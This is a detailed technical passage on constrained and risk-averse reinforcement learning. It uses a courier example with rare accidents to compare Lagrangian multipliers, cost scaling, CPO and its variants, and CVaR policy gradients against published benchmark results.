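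In their experiments, the cap on the multiplier does not seem to have been the main obstacle to staying within budget. On the training tasks, the average multiplier peaked at between 25% and 46% of λ_max. On unfamiliar tasks, the multiplier reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, compared with the same network at λ = 0. But the agent still exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes in one running task and 16% in the other. A higher λ wouldn't necessarily have helped, since in both navigation tasks the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose with the multiplier. One possible reason is that the network predicts only the cost of the next step, so the agent can avoid a small immediate cost and still move towards a larger one.

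### How fast λ can rise

Even without an upper bound, λ may not reach 200 before training ends. The textbook update adds η times the excess cost to λ, while SafePO passes the excess to the Adam optimizer. SafePO's documentation lists an initial λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. OmniSafe's multiplier code has no default optimizer. Each run's configuration must name one, so a designer has to check it to see how λ changes.

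Adam's step is approximately

η m / √v

where m is a running average of recent gradients and v a running average of their squares. For the multiplier, the gradient is the excess cost with its sign reversed. If the excess stays at Δ, then m has the size of Δ and so does √v. They cancel, and λ rises by η at every update regardless of how large the violation is.

| Update rule, η = 0.035 | Rise in λ when the excess is 25 | Rise in λ when the excess is 0.009 | Updates for the courier to reach λ = 200 |
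|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.875 | 0.0003 | about 635,000 |
| Adam | 0.035 | 0.035 | about 5,700 |

The excess of 25 is SafePO's example, and 0.009 is the courier's excess when it always takes the fast route. At the same learning rate, Adam changes λ more slowly than the ordinary update after large violations and faster after small ones, so it works much better for rare accidents.

λ may still grow too slowly. SafePO trains most of its robots for 10 million steps and updates λ once per epoch, the batch of experience between policy updates. OmniSafe's tutorial shows a run of the same length with 20,000 steps per epoch, which allows 500 updates. At 0.035 per update, λ would reach 17.5 after 500 updates and about 61 after 1,750. SafePO trains its four-legged robot for 100 million steps, which would allow 5,000 updates at the same epoch length and bring λ to 175. In all these cases, the courier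 would still take the fast route every time when training stopped.

Noise makes λ rise even more slowly. If each update uses 30 fast trips, the measured accident rate is usually 0 and occasionally 0.033 or more. The excess still averages 0.009, but its root mean square is 0.020, so Adam's average step is only about 0.016 and the courier would need about 12,900 updates.

The weight of cost relative to reward therefore cannot exceed the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, a limit that rises with longer training. The designer can raise the learning rate or start λ at a higher value. OmniSafe's tutorial warns that the agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may violate the constraint otherwise. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) also write in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the effectiveness of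 these methods depends crucially on λ, and that there is little empirical evidence about the standard practice of updating it automatically.

### Changing the unit of cost

Another remedy is to record each accident as 1,000 instead of 1 and raise the limit from 0.001 to 1. This permits the same number of accidents, but λ is the penalty per unit of cost and each accident now counts as 1,000 units, so λ* falls from 200 to 0.2. Adam reaches that value in six updates, and an upper bound of 100 on λ no longer prevents λ from reaching it.

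The same value of λ can therefore have very different effects in two programs. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings. If a program applies this scaling before multiplying costs by λ, the courier's multiplier has to reach 2,000 to have the same effect as 200 without the scaling. A designer can't tell from a log of λ alone whether the multiplier is high enough.

A larger unit also has a drawback. At λ = 0.2, dividing by 1 + λ barely changes anything. In a mixed batch of 30 trips with one accident, the update favours the careful route by 9.4, and in a batch without accidents it favours the fast route by 1.7. A maximum gradient length of 4 would shorten the updates with accidents and leave the others unchanged, so the courier would still prefer the fast route. The careful route would win only once λ passed about 2.1, ten times the value that should suffice, because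 by then the division would have shrunk the accident-free updates enough. A designer who chooses a large unit to avoid waiting for λ to rise therefore has to make sure that the program doesn't cut off the rare large updates.

### Matching the two gradients

Stooke and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on units altogether. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ρ, the best policy stays the same but λ* is multiplied by ρ, and every setting of the multiplier's update has to change with it. The balance between reward and cost can also shift during a single run as the agent improves. They therefore rescale the cost gradient at each update:

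∇L = (1 − u) ∇J_R − u β ∇J_C

where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient. At λ = 1, reward and cost contribute equally to the update, whatever their units.

For the courier, raising the share of fast trips increases reward at a rate of 2 and cost at a rate of 0.01, so β is 200. The two parts of the update cancel when u is one half, which now makes λ* 1. If the accident happened once in a million trips, β would be 2,000,000 and λ* would still be 1. β supplies most of the penalty that λ would otherwise have to build up over thousands of updates, but it doesn't cap the weight of cost relative to reward, because λ can still rise without limit.

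In one test of β, a simple simulated robot moved to a series of goals, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The cost limit was 25, and the settings for updating λ were the same throughout. Without β, training differed greatly across the three reward scales. Multiplying rewards by 10 had the same effect as making λ respond a tenth as strongly, and λ had not settled by the end of that run. With β, the cost curves were nearly identical across the three scales, as were the reward curves after correcting for scale. Experiments with the four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50 gave similar results.

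They also tried measuring how far the policy's action probabilities would move if it learned only from reward or only from cost, and using the ratio of those distances as β. This worked too, but the results were less uniform across reward scales.

The same cancellation removes information about severity. If the designer records each accident as 1,000 instead of 1, the cost gradient becomes 1,000 times as long and β becomes 1,000 times as small, so their product, which is all that reaches the policy, doesn't change. A designer who considers an accident worse than before has to lower the limit d relative to the recorded cost. The recorded size still affects λ through the excess J_C − d, but multiplying both the cost and the limit by 1,000 only makes λ respond faster and permits the same number of accidents. If one cost signal includes both accidents and scraped bumpers, their relative sizes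 still matter, because β rescales the whole gradient.

Rare accidents make β hard to estimate. Without an accident in the batch, the measured cost gradient consists mostly of errors in the cost critic. Because this gradient is very small, β becomes very large and gives those errors as much influence as the reward. Stooke and colleagues smooth β over roughly the last ten updates, or about 300 trips at 30 trips per update. A courier at its accident limit has a 74% chance of completing that many trips without an accident. Both of their test tasks limited a cost that occurs many times per episode, so they don't show how β behaves when accidents are rare.

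Another problem arises if the designer adds the constraint after the agent has learned to maximize reward. At a peak of the reward, ∇J_R is zero, so β is also zero and the whole update vanishes whatever the value of λ. Noise in the gradient would probably push a real agent off the peak, but the pressure to become safer would start out very weak.

### Centering and standardizing cost advantages

The last rescaling happens before λ is applied. Most programs center the advantages by subtracting the batch average, and some also standardize them by dividing by the standard deviation. OmniSafe has separate switches for standardizing the reward advantages and the cost advantages, and another pair for normalizing the rewards and costs themselves. SafePO has settings for normalizing observations, rewards and costs, but the code in its documentation normalizes only observations. In SafePO's experiments,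 normalizing observations consistently helped, but normalizing rewards sometimes made results worse.

In a batch of 30 trips with one accident, recorded as a cost of 1, centering gives the accident a score of 0.97 and every other trip −0.03. Standardizing raises the accident's score to 5.39. That score is the same whether the designer records an accident as 1 or as 1,000, because the scale cancels, as M did in the standardized groups of language-model answers. Here, however, the program multiplies the score by λ afterwards, and λ can compensate for any fixed scale.

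The table shows how high λ must be before the average update stops favouring the fast route, for batches with 15 trips on each route. It assumes the cost advantages come only from accidents that actually happen.

| Treatment of the advantages | λ at which the two routes balance |
|---|---|
| Center reward and cost | 200 |
| Standardize reward and cost separately, then combine them | about 37 |
| Combine them as reward minus λ times cost, then standardize the result | none |

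Standardizing the cost separately makes a rare accident count for more, so a lower λ is enough. Standardizing after combining the reward and cost brings back the cap that made M ineffective. An accident-free batch favours the fast route by 2, while a batch with one accident can't favour the careful route by more than 0.37, however large λ is. A designer can introduce this cap without noticing, because the simplest way to use the Lagrangian method is to pass the combined reward r − λc to an ordinary algorithm, and many of these standardize their advantages by default.

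When accidents are rare, separate standardization can amplify the cost critic's errors. The critic's predictions contribute to the advantages, so even a batch without accidents contains small differences. Suppose the critic has learned that the fast route carries a risk of 0.01 and the careful route none. In a mixed batch, choosing the fast route then raises the predicted cost by 0.005, and choosing the careful route lowers it by 0.005. Standardizing turns these numbers into 1 and −1, which gives the courier a strong and correct signal from trips without accidents. If the critic has learned nothing, standardizing also scales its random errors to a standard deviation of 1, and at λ = 37 they would be 37 times as large as the reward signal. With centering alone, errors of 0.0001 would grow only to 0.02 even at λ = 200. For rare accidents, I think centering is safer until the designer has checked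 the cost critic against measured accident rates.

Normalizing the costs themselves is riskier, because it can change the limit. The program uses the average cost J_C to update λ, and if it calculates J_C from normalized costs, d no longer refers to accidents per trip. With an accident rate of q, the standard deviation of the recorded cost is close to √q, so the normalized average is about q/√q = √q. A limit of 0.001 on that average allows about one accident in a million trips instead of one in a thousand. The program should therefore compare the limit with the average raw cost, even if it rescales the cost everywhere else.

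## Enforcing the limit at each policy update: constrained policy optimization

Lagrangian methods carry the multiplier λ over from one update to the next, so it can lag, overshoot or hit a cap. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm, CPO, that calculates λ from scratch at every update. At each update, CPO searches for the policy change that increases reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. It extends trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that restricts how far the policy can move in one update.

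### How one update works

The algorithm runs the current policy π_k and uses those episodes to predict how a slightly different policy π would do. An exact prediction would require knowing which situations π would encounter. CPO assumes that π would encounter the same situations as π_k and differ only in its actions. The predicted cost is then

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ)

where E[A_C] is the average cost advantage of π's actions in the situations that π_k visited, and γ is the discount factor. CPO predicts the reward in the same way. These predictions are called *surrogates*, and they are accurate when π is close to π_k.

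CPO keeps π close to the current policy by limiting the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. The policies within this limit, δ, form the *trust region*. With δ = 0.01, a courier that takes the fast route half the time can shift to taking it between about 43% and 57% of the time in one update.

For a neural network, even this problem is too hard to solve directly, so CPO replaces the surrogates with straight lines and the KL divergence with a quadratic. If x is the change in the policy's parameters, the problem becomes

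maximize gᵀx subject to Δ + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g is the reward gradient, b is the constraint gradient, Δ is the current excess J_C − d, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution has the form

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where λ is the price of cost and μ is the price of moving away from the current policy. (Achiam and colleagues write ν for the first and λ for the second.) The network may have thousands of parameters, but with one cost limit the algorithm has to find only these two numbers. If both limits bind, they are

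μ = √((q − r²/s) / (2δ − Δ²/s)) and λ = (r + μΔ)/s

with q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If the best step within the trust region already meets the cost limit, λ is zero.

The straight lines and the quadratic are approximations, so CPO uses a *line search* to check the proposed step against the surrogate cost and the KL limit, and to shorten the step until it satisfies both.

Sometimes no step works. If the policy is over the limit and Δ²/s is greater than 2δ, even the shortest route back to the limit leads out of the trust region. CPO then ignores reward and takes a *recovery step*, which reduces cost as much as the trust region allows:

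x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b

### The courier under CPO

The courier's policy has one parameter, the share p of fast trips, so g = 2, b = 0.01 and H = 1/(p(1 − p)). Suppose the algorithm knows these values exactly, δ is 0.01, and the line search never shortens a step. A courier that starts at p = 0.5 has five times the permitted accidents. Reaching the limit in one update would require cutting p by 0.4, but the trust region at first allows a cut of only 0.07. CPO takes six recovery steps to bring p down to about 0.115, and the seventh update stops at the limit, p = 0.1.

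A courier that starts at p = 0.01 is well within the limit. In the first three updates, only the trust region restricts it, and λ is zero. In the fourth, the limit stops the courier at p = 0.1, and λ is g/b = 2/0.01 = 200. This is as high as in the Lagrangian method, but λ goes from 0 to 200 in a single update. If the accident happened once in a million trips and the designer allowed one in ten million, λ would reach 2,000,000 in the same four updates, provided the algorithm could still measure b.

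### Why the unit of cost doesn't matter

If the designer records each accident as 1,000 and multiplies the limit by 1,000, both Δ and b become 1,000 times as large, so the condition Δ + bᵀx ≤ 0 still excludes the same steps. As in the Lagrangian method, λ becomes one thousandth as large, so λb stays the same. The recovery step also stays the same, because its formula divides b by its own length. Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes λ and μ but not x. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a penalty, or a starting value, learning rate or cap for λ.

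This works only if b and Δ are in the same unit. At p = 0.5, the recorded cost of a trip has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If a program standardizes the cost advantages but leaves Δ in accidents per trip, b becomes 14 times too large, and the algorithm calculates that it can reach the limit by cutting p by 0.028 when it actually has to cut p by 0.4. Achiam and colleagues had a similar problem in their experiments. With one setting of their advantage estimator, the constraint gradient was much too large for the more complex robots, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They had to search for a better setting, so CPO still requires some tuning, even though λ no longer has to be tuned.

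The trust region also limits how much one accident can change the policy, as a maximum gradient length does. Near the courier's limit, few batches contain an accident. The recovery step after a batch with an accident can be no longer than the steps towards the fast route after the batches without one. Unless a critic retains information from earlier accidents, this brings back the normalization cap. That problem comes from noisy cost estimates, and a correct λ doesn't solve it.

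### What the guarantee is worth

Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm of its kind with guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction at every update. Their bound on the cost after an update is

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all situations, of the new policy's average cost advantage measured against the old policy.

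The surrogate assumes that the new policy encounters the same situations as the old one, and the proof derives the bound by limiting how different those situations can be. A changed action can affect every later step, which contributes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The resulting errors in cost also add up over the episode, which contributes the second. A standard inequality then bounds the difference between the policies' action probabilities in terms of the KL limit δ.

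With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the multiple of ε_C is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. With γ = 0.995, which Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about 5,600.

Suppose each of the courier's trips consists of many decisions. If a trip were a single decision, γ would be 0, the surrogate would be exact and the permitted excess would be zero. At one junction, a risky turn raises the expected number of accidents by 0.01, and the new policy takes it 7 percentage points more often. Then ε_C is at least 0.0007, and the bound permits an excess of 0.98 accidents per trip. The designer asked for at most 0.001, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

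Reducing δ to 0.00001 makes each step about 32 times shorter, which also reduces ε_C and lowers the permitted excess to about 0.001. Even then, the courier could have twice the permitted accidents, and training would take far longer.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that is guaranteed to stay within the limit. It adds a safety margin to the predicted cost that grows with the size of the policy change. For discount factors near 1, the margin grows so quickly that steps may be very small, so they replaced it with the trust region. The practical algorithm therefore has only the weaker guarantee, which assumes that the surrogate problem is solved exactly and without sampling error.

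### The original experiments

A worst-case bound can be far from typical behaviour. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. The robots were a simple point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and the cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10 per episode.

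"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with an ordinary Lagrangian update that used the same trust region. In the paper's plots, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit on every task and kept it there, while the Lagrangian agent often exceeded the limit or became too cautious. On the circle task, the ant trained with the Lagrangian update stayed close to its limit for about 350 updates. Then it learned to run, and its cost rose sharply because the multiplier couldn't increase fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point robots within their limits but could greatly reduce their reward.

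Fixed penalties were even more sensitive to tuning. On the circle task, the ant maximized reward and accumulated very high costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, but at 5 it avoided costs and never learned to earn any reward.

On all but one task in these tests, Achiam and colleagues helped CPO by adding to the cost a learned prediction of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state, then limiting the total. This gives a safety margin and spreads a rare cost over the steps that lead up to it. Their main plots show the total rather than the true cost. In a separate comparison, CPO came close to meeting the limit on the true cost without the prediction, and adding it removed most of the excess.

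None of the tasks had rare costs. The strictest limit was 0.1 bombs per episode, and each update used 50,000 steps, or about 3,300 episodes of 15 steps. An agent at that limit would hit roughly 330 bombs per update, while a courier at its own limit would have about three accidents in the same number of episodes.

### The Safety Gym comparison

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO on the 18 Safety Gym tasks with safety costs. The table shows averages over all tasks, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

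| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess over the cost limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the unconstrained agent's excess, while the Lagrangian methods removed about 98%. Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so by their standard CPO's higher reward doesn't make up for this. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO's excess was 1.065, slightly more than unconstrained PPO's. The Lagrangian agents met the limit there mostly by accomplishing little or nothing, with rewards of 0 and 0.054.

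Ray and colleagues attribute the result to CPO's approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also tested CPO without the learned prediction of unsafe states, which had given it a helpful margin before. They used only three runs per task and warn that their hand-tuned settings don't show each algorithm's best performance.

CPO keeps no record of past violations, which may also have contributed. If approximation errors add 0.001 to the courier's accident rate at every update, CPO measures the excess, computes a step back to the limit, and ends up 0.001 above it again, so the rate stays at 0.002. A Lagrange multiplier carried over between updates would keep rising until the average excess disappeared. Recalculating λ from scratch at each update prevents windup but discards the evidence that previous corrections were too small.

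### Limiting the long-run average

Later comparisons don't all favour the Lagrangian methods. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, adapted CPO to problems that have no natural end, where the designer limits the average cost per step without discounting. CPO's bound is useless there, since it goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. Theirs depends instead on how quickly the system forgets its past, which they measure with the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition probabilities. For a policy that meets its limit, the excess after the next update is at most

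√(2δ) σ ε_C

where σ = 1/√(1 − e) and e is the largest eigenvalue below 1.

If e is 0.99, then σ is 10, and with the δ of 0.0001 used in the experiments, the permitted excess per step is 0.14ε_C. At that δ, the courier's new policy can take the risky turn only about 0.7 percentage points more often, so ε_C is about 0.00007 and the permitted excess is 0.00001 per step. This is far tighter than a bound of 0.98 accidents per trip, but over a trip of 1,000 steps the excess can still reach 0.01 accidents, ten times the limit.

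ACPO got 52.5% more reward than CPO when a point robot collected apples and 41.1% more when an ant did, without more violations. Agnihotri and colleagues trained CPO with a discount of 0.999 but scored it on undiscounted averages, which probably put it at some disadvantage. Their Lagrangian versions of PPO and of a trust region method did worst on several tasks, getting the lowest rewards and exceeding the cost limit. This reverses the Safety Gym result, and it comes partly from the circle and gathering tasks on which CPO first did well. The ranking therefore seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the tuning.

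### Building the limit into the trust region

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes PCPO, a variant of CPO that moves the policy back into the allowed set between updates. It is more stable but earns less reward. FOCOPS and CUP build on the same idea with updates that take less computation. Other methods keep the trust region but limit the CVaR of cost, or use Cantelli's inequality to limit the tail of the cost distribution.

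Milosevic and colleagues argue that CPO oscillates because its cost estimates are noisy and because the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, makes the trust region itself depend on the remaining allowance. It replaces the KL limit with

KL + βB ≤ δ

where β sets the strength of the barrier B. If m is the remaining allowance d − J_C and a is the predicted increase in cost, then

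B = φ(m − a) − φ(m) + φ′(m)a

and any step with a predicted cost above the limit is forbidden. The function φ is curved so that B grows faster as the policy approaches the limit. Steps that raise cost become shorter, while steps that leave it unchanged keep their full length. As β approaches zero, the update becomes CPO's.

C-TRPO also changes the recovery rule. Once the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm keeps reducing cost until it falls to 80% of the limit, so the policy doesn't immediately exceed the limit again.

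Milosevic and colleagues compared ten algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. The table shows the total excess cost over training for three of the algorithms.

| Task | TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2,774 | 1,324 | 244 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 2,547 | 1,142 | 105 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 6,076 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
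| Humanoid with a speed limit | 1,110 | 117 | 186 |
| Racing car on a circle | 4,890 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| Point robot reaching goals | 4,095 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 2,828 | 2,701 | 2,626 |
| Car robot pressing buttons | 10,343 | 6,067 | 6,300 |

C-TRPO reduced the excess greatly on three of the speed-limit tasks and less on the racing task. On the other four tasks, it made little difference or was slightly worse. Its final reward was within 3% of CPO's on six tasks, and both methods earned very little reward on the remaining two. The new recovery rule explains only part of the gain, since C-TRPO without it still had less excess than CPO with it.

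CPO exceeded its limit less during training than the Lagrangian method on all eight tasks, which again differs from the Safety Gym results. At the end of training, though, the Lagrangian method was within the limit on average and CPO was not. The exact-penalty method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues exceeded the limit less than C-TRPO on six of the eight tasks, but on the racing task it earned only 0.9, compared with 30.3 for C-TRPO.

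When accidents are rare, C-TRPO reintroduces the dependence on the unit of cost that CPO had removed. Milosevic and colleagues use φ(x) = x log x with β = 1, because this φ performed best in their tests. Then B equals m when a step uses up the whole allowance. The courier's allowance is at most 0.001 accidents, so B can use at most a tenth of a step limit of 0.01, and the method behaves almost exactly like CPO. The worst-case bound on cost shrinks by at most about 5%.

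If the designer records each accident as 1,000 and sets the limit to 1, the barrier becomes strong enough that a courier that has used none of its allowance can use at most about 14% of it in one update. With the alternative φ(x) = −log x, which Milosevic and colleagues also consider, B depends only on the fraction a/m, so no update can use more than about 13% of the remaining allowance, whatever number the designer assigns to an accident.

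## Optimizing the worst fraction of outcomes: CVaR

A designer can keep the penalty M in the reward, without a separate limit on accidents, and have the agent maximize its average return over the worst episodes rather than over all of them. The penalty for one accident in 100 trips may have little effect on the average over all 100, but it has much more on the average over the worst five.

### Value at risk and CVaR

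The *value at risk* (VaR) at level α is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of episodes. Formally, it is the smallest number z such that the return is z or less with probability at least α. CVaR averages everything inside that fraction:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(Z) dβ

Here Z is the return of an episode. CVaR is the ordinary average return at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α approaches zero.

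Suppose M is 50 and α is 0.05. The worst 5% of fast trips consist of the 1% that end in an accident, with a return of −40, and another 4% with the usual return of 10. The fast route's CVaR is their average, (0.01 × (−40) + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 0. The careful route always earns 8, so its CVaR is also 8. An agent that maximizes the ordinary average chooses the fast route, by 9.5 to 8, while an agent that maximizes CVaR chooses the careful route, by 8 to 0. VaR would not reflect the accidents, because the return at the 5% mark is 10 however large M is.

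Papers often define CVaR more simply, as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. This works when returns vary continuously, but it gives the wrong answer for the courier. Every fast trip has a return at or below the VaR of 10, so the simpler definition averages all of them and gives 9.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev excluded distributions where a single value has positive probability from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) to keep the mathematics simple, then covered them in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). A program that calculates the courier's CVaR has to include only enough ordinary trips to fill up the worst 5%.

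Rockafellar and Uryasev were writing about investment portfolios. Their main result, restated for returns instead of losses, is the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = max over k of { k − (1/α) E[max(0, k − Z)] }

The number k acts as a target, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. For the fast route, k = 10 gives 10 − 0.5/0.05 = 0, while k = 8 gives −1.6 and k = 12 gives −38. The value of k that maximizes the formula is always the VaR, and the maximum is the CVaR. The formula contains only an ordinary average, which a program can estimate from sampled episodes.

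### A cap of 1/α

CVaR also has a *dual form*, which Godbout and Durand (2025) use in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Each possible outcome gets a weight ξ, and the weights are as unfavourable to the agent as the two conditions allow. Godbout and Durand call the maximum weight, 1/α, a "perturbation budget". At α = 0.05 it is 20. The accident gets this full weight, which raises its effective probability from 1% to 20%, so the fast route's CVaR is 10 − 0.2M. This falls below the careful route's 8 once the penalty M exceeds 10, whereas an agent that maximizes the average prefers the careful route only when M exceeds 200.

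The table gives the penalty at which the two routes break even.

| Accident probability on the fast route | Ordinary average | CVaR at α = 0.05 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.000001 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

CVaR lowers the required penalty by a factor of at most 1/α. For an accident that happens once in a million trips, the penalty at α = 0.05 still has to be 10,000 times the reward for an ordinary trip, which is large enough to cause the same clipping and rescaling problems as a maximal penalty.

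A smaller α raises the cap. At α = 0.000001, any M above 2 would be enough even for the one-in-a-million accident, but the agent would need a million episodes to see one in the worst fraction. A larger α lets other kinds of bad luck into the worst fraction. If α is 0.05 and accidents happen once in a million trips, they make up only 0.002% of the worst 5%. If traffic also affects the courier's reward, nearly all the rest will be trips with heavy traffic, and the courier will mostly learn to avoid traffic jams.

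### Rescaling and clipping

CVaR is *positively homogeneous*, so multiplying all returns by a positive constant multiplies the CVaR by the same constant. If a program divides all rewards by 10, the fast route's CVaR is still 0 and the careful route's is 0.8, so the agent still prefers the careful route. Subtracting a constant from every return doesn't change the ranking either. Rankings based on an ordinary average are also unaffected by these changes.

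CVaR can't undo clipping, because clipping changes the rewards by different amounts. If the courier earns its reward one parcel at a time, clipping reduces the loss from an accident to 1, as before. The fast route's CVaR is then 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the fast route ranks first again. A smaller α doesn't help, because even a fast trip with an accident now earns 9, and no weighted average of 9s and 10s can be as low as 8.

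### How earlier rewards change the agent's caution

An agent that maximizes the CVaR of its total return has to consider the rewards it has already collected when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary agent can ignore them because they don't affect which action is best. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, only the shortfall below the target k matters, and whether an accident causes a shortfall depends on what the agent has earned so far.

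Suppose each episode consists of two trips, M is 50, and even the careful route has a tiny accident risk. The best plan is to take the careful route twice, with a target of 16. If the first trip ends in an accident, the courier is at −42 and can't get back to 16. Every result of the second trip is then a shortfall, so only the average counts, and the courier should take the fast route. If the courier instead receives a bonus of 60 on the first trip, an accident on the second would still leave it above 16, so again it has no reason to be careful. Ray and colleagues object that risk measures mix task performance with safety, and this applies here because high earnings can offset an accident.

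To follow such a plan, the agent needs its running total as an extra input. Another approach replaces the running total with a risk level that changes after every step, which is easier to handle because it always lies between 0 and 1. Researchers built several algorithms on a 2015 version of this idea, but a 2023 paper presented small problems in which it picks the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand trace the error to the weights, which the algorithm chooses separately for each situation and risk level. These choices may not fit together into one valid set of weights for whole episodes. When they don't, the algorithm overestimates the policy's CVaR, so the policy looks safer than it is. Godbout and Durand also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for the level the designer wants.

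### The CVaR policy gradient

Most practical methods avoid this step-by-step calculation and work with the returns of whole episodes. The standard version, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2015, estimates the gradient as

(1/(αN)) Σ 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] (Rᵢ − q) ∇log π(episode i)

where N is the number of episodes in the batch, Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the batch's estimate of the VaR. The term 1[Rᵢ ≤ q] is 1 for episodes in the worst fraction and 0 for the rest. The last term is the direction in parameter space that makes the actions of episode i more probable.

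The factor Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update only makes the actions in bad episodes less likely. Good actions become more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the effective sample size for CVaR as the tail fraction times the batch size. With a batch of N = 400 episodes and a tail fraction of α = 0.05, the algorithm learns from 20 episodes and discards 380. Dividing the gradient by α restores its average size but doesn't recover the information in the discarded episodes.

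The gradient can also vanish altogether because of what *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls a *tail barrier*. If the worst episodes all have the same return, then Rᵢ = q for every episode the algorithm keeps, and the update is zero. Suppose the courier takes each route half the time. In a batch of 400 trips without an accident, the worst 20 are all careful trips with a return of 8, so the courier learns nothing from the batch. This happens in about 13% of batches at an accident rate of 0.01, and in 99.98% at a rate of one in a million.

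Greenberg and colleagues found a worse case in a simulated maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. A short path to the goal crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes away 32 points on average. The long path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at α = 0.05. Early in training, most episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard and end with the same return of −32. The standard method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but it never learned from those episodes because they were never among the worst 5%. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*.

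They also prove that this state is hard to leave. If the worst fraction β of returns is identical and β is larger than α, the probability that the algorithm escapes within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

### Where the courier starts

The courier has a similar problem even when the gradient doesn't vanish. Suppose M is 50 and the courier takes the fast route on 98% of its trips. A batch of 400 trips then contains about 4 accidents and 8 careful trips. The worst 20 trips are the 4 accidents, the 8 careful trips and 8 ordinary fast ones, so q is 10. Each careful trip falls short of q by 2. Each accident falls short by 50, but only one fast trip in 100 ends in an accident, so the average shortfall per fast trip is 0.5. The update therefore makes the careful route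 less likely.

If the courier takes each route half the time, the worst 20 trips are 2 accidents and 18 careful trips. Now q is 8, the careful trips have no shortfall, and the update favours the careful route.

For any M between 2 and 200, training moves a courier that takes the fast route on more than about 96% of trips towards always taking it, and a courier below that share towards always taking the careful route. Whether M exceeds the break-even penalty of 10 determines which of these policies has the better CVaR, but not which one training will find. A designer who first trains the courier to maximize average reward and then switches to CVaR needs M to exceed 200, or 2,000,000 if accidents happen once in a million trips. CVaR reduces the required penalty by a factor of 20 only if the courier still tries the careful route often enough.

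### Sampling harder conditions and a softer risk level

Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The first is a *soft risk level*, which starts at 1 (the ordinary average) and falls steadily to α over the first 80% of training, so the agent learns from successful episodes early on. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns, such as a guard who appears often or imposes a large penalty, and samples them more often. It still draws 20% of each batch from the original distribution of conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent improves.

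In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when the sampler and the soft risk level were combined. With the sampler alone, it remained blind to success. With the soft risk level alone, it learned the short path. The courier would do the same at M = 50, because training starts by optimizing the average, which is better on the fast route, and the courier is above the 96% line by the time the risk level falls.

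The algorithm multiplies each sampled episode by a correction factor. Exact factors would, on average, keep the extra dangerous episodes from distorting the estimate. Greenberg and colleagues clip the factors to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which may explain some of the combined method's extra caution. If the sampler makes an accident 100 times as common, the correct factor is 1/100. Clipping would raise it to 1/5, making the accident count 20 times as much as it should and strengthening the penalty.

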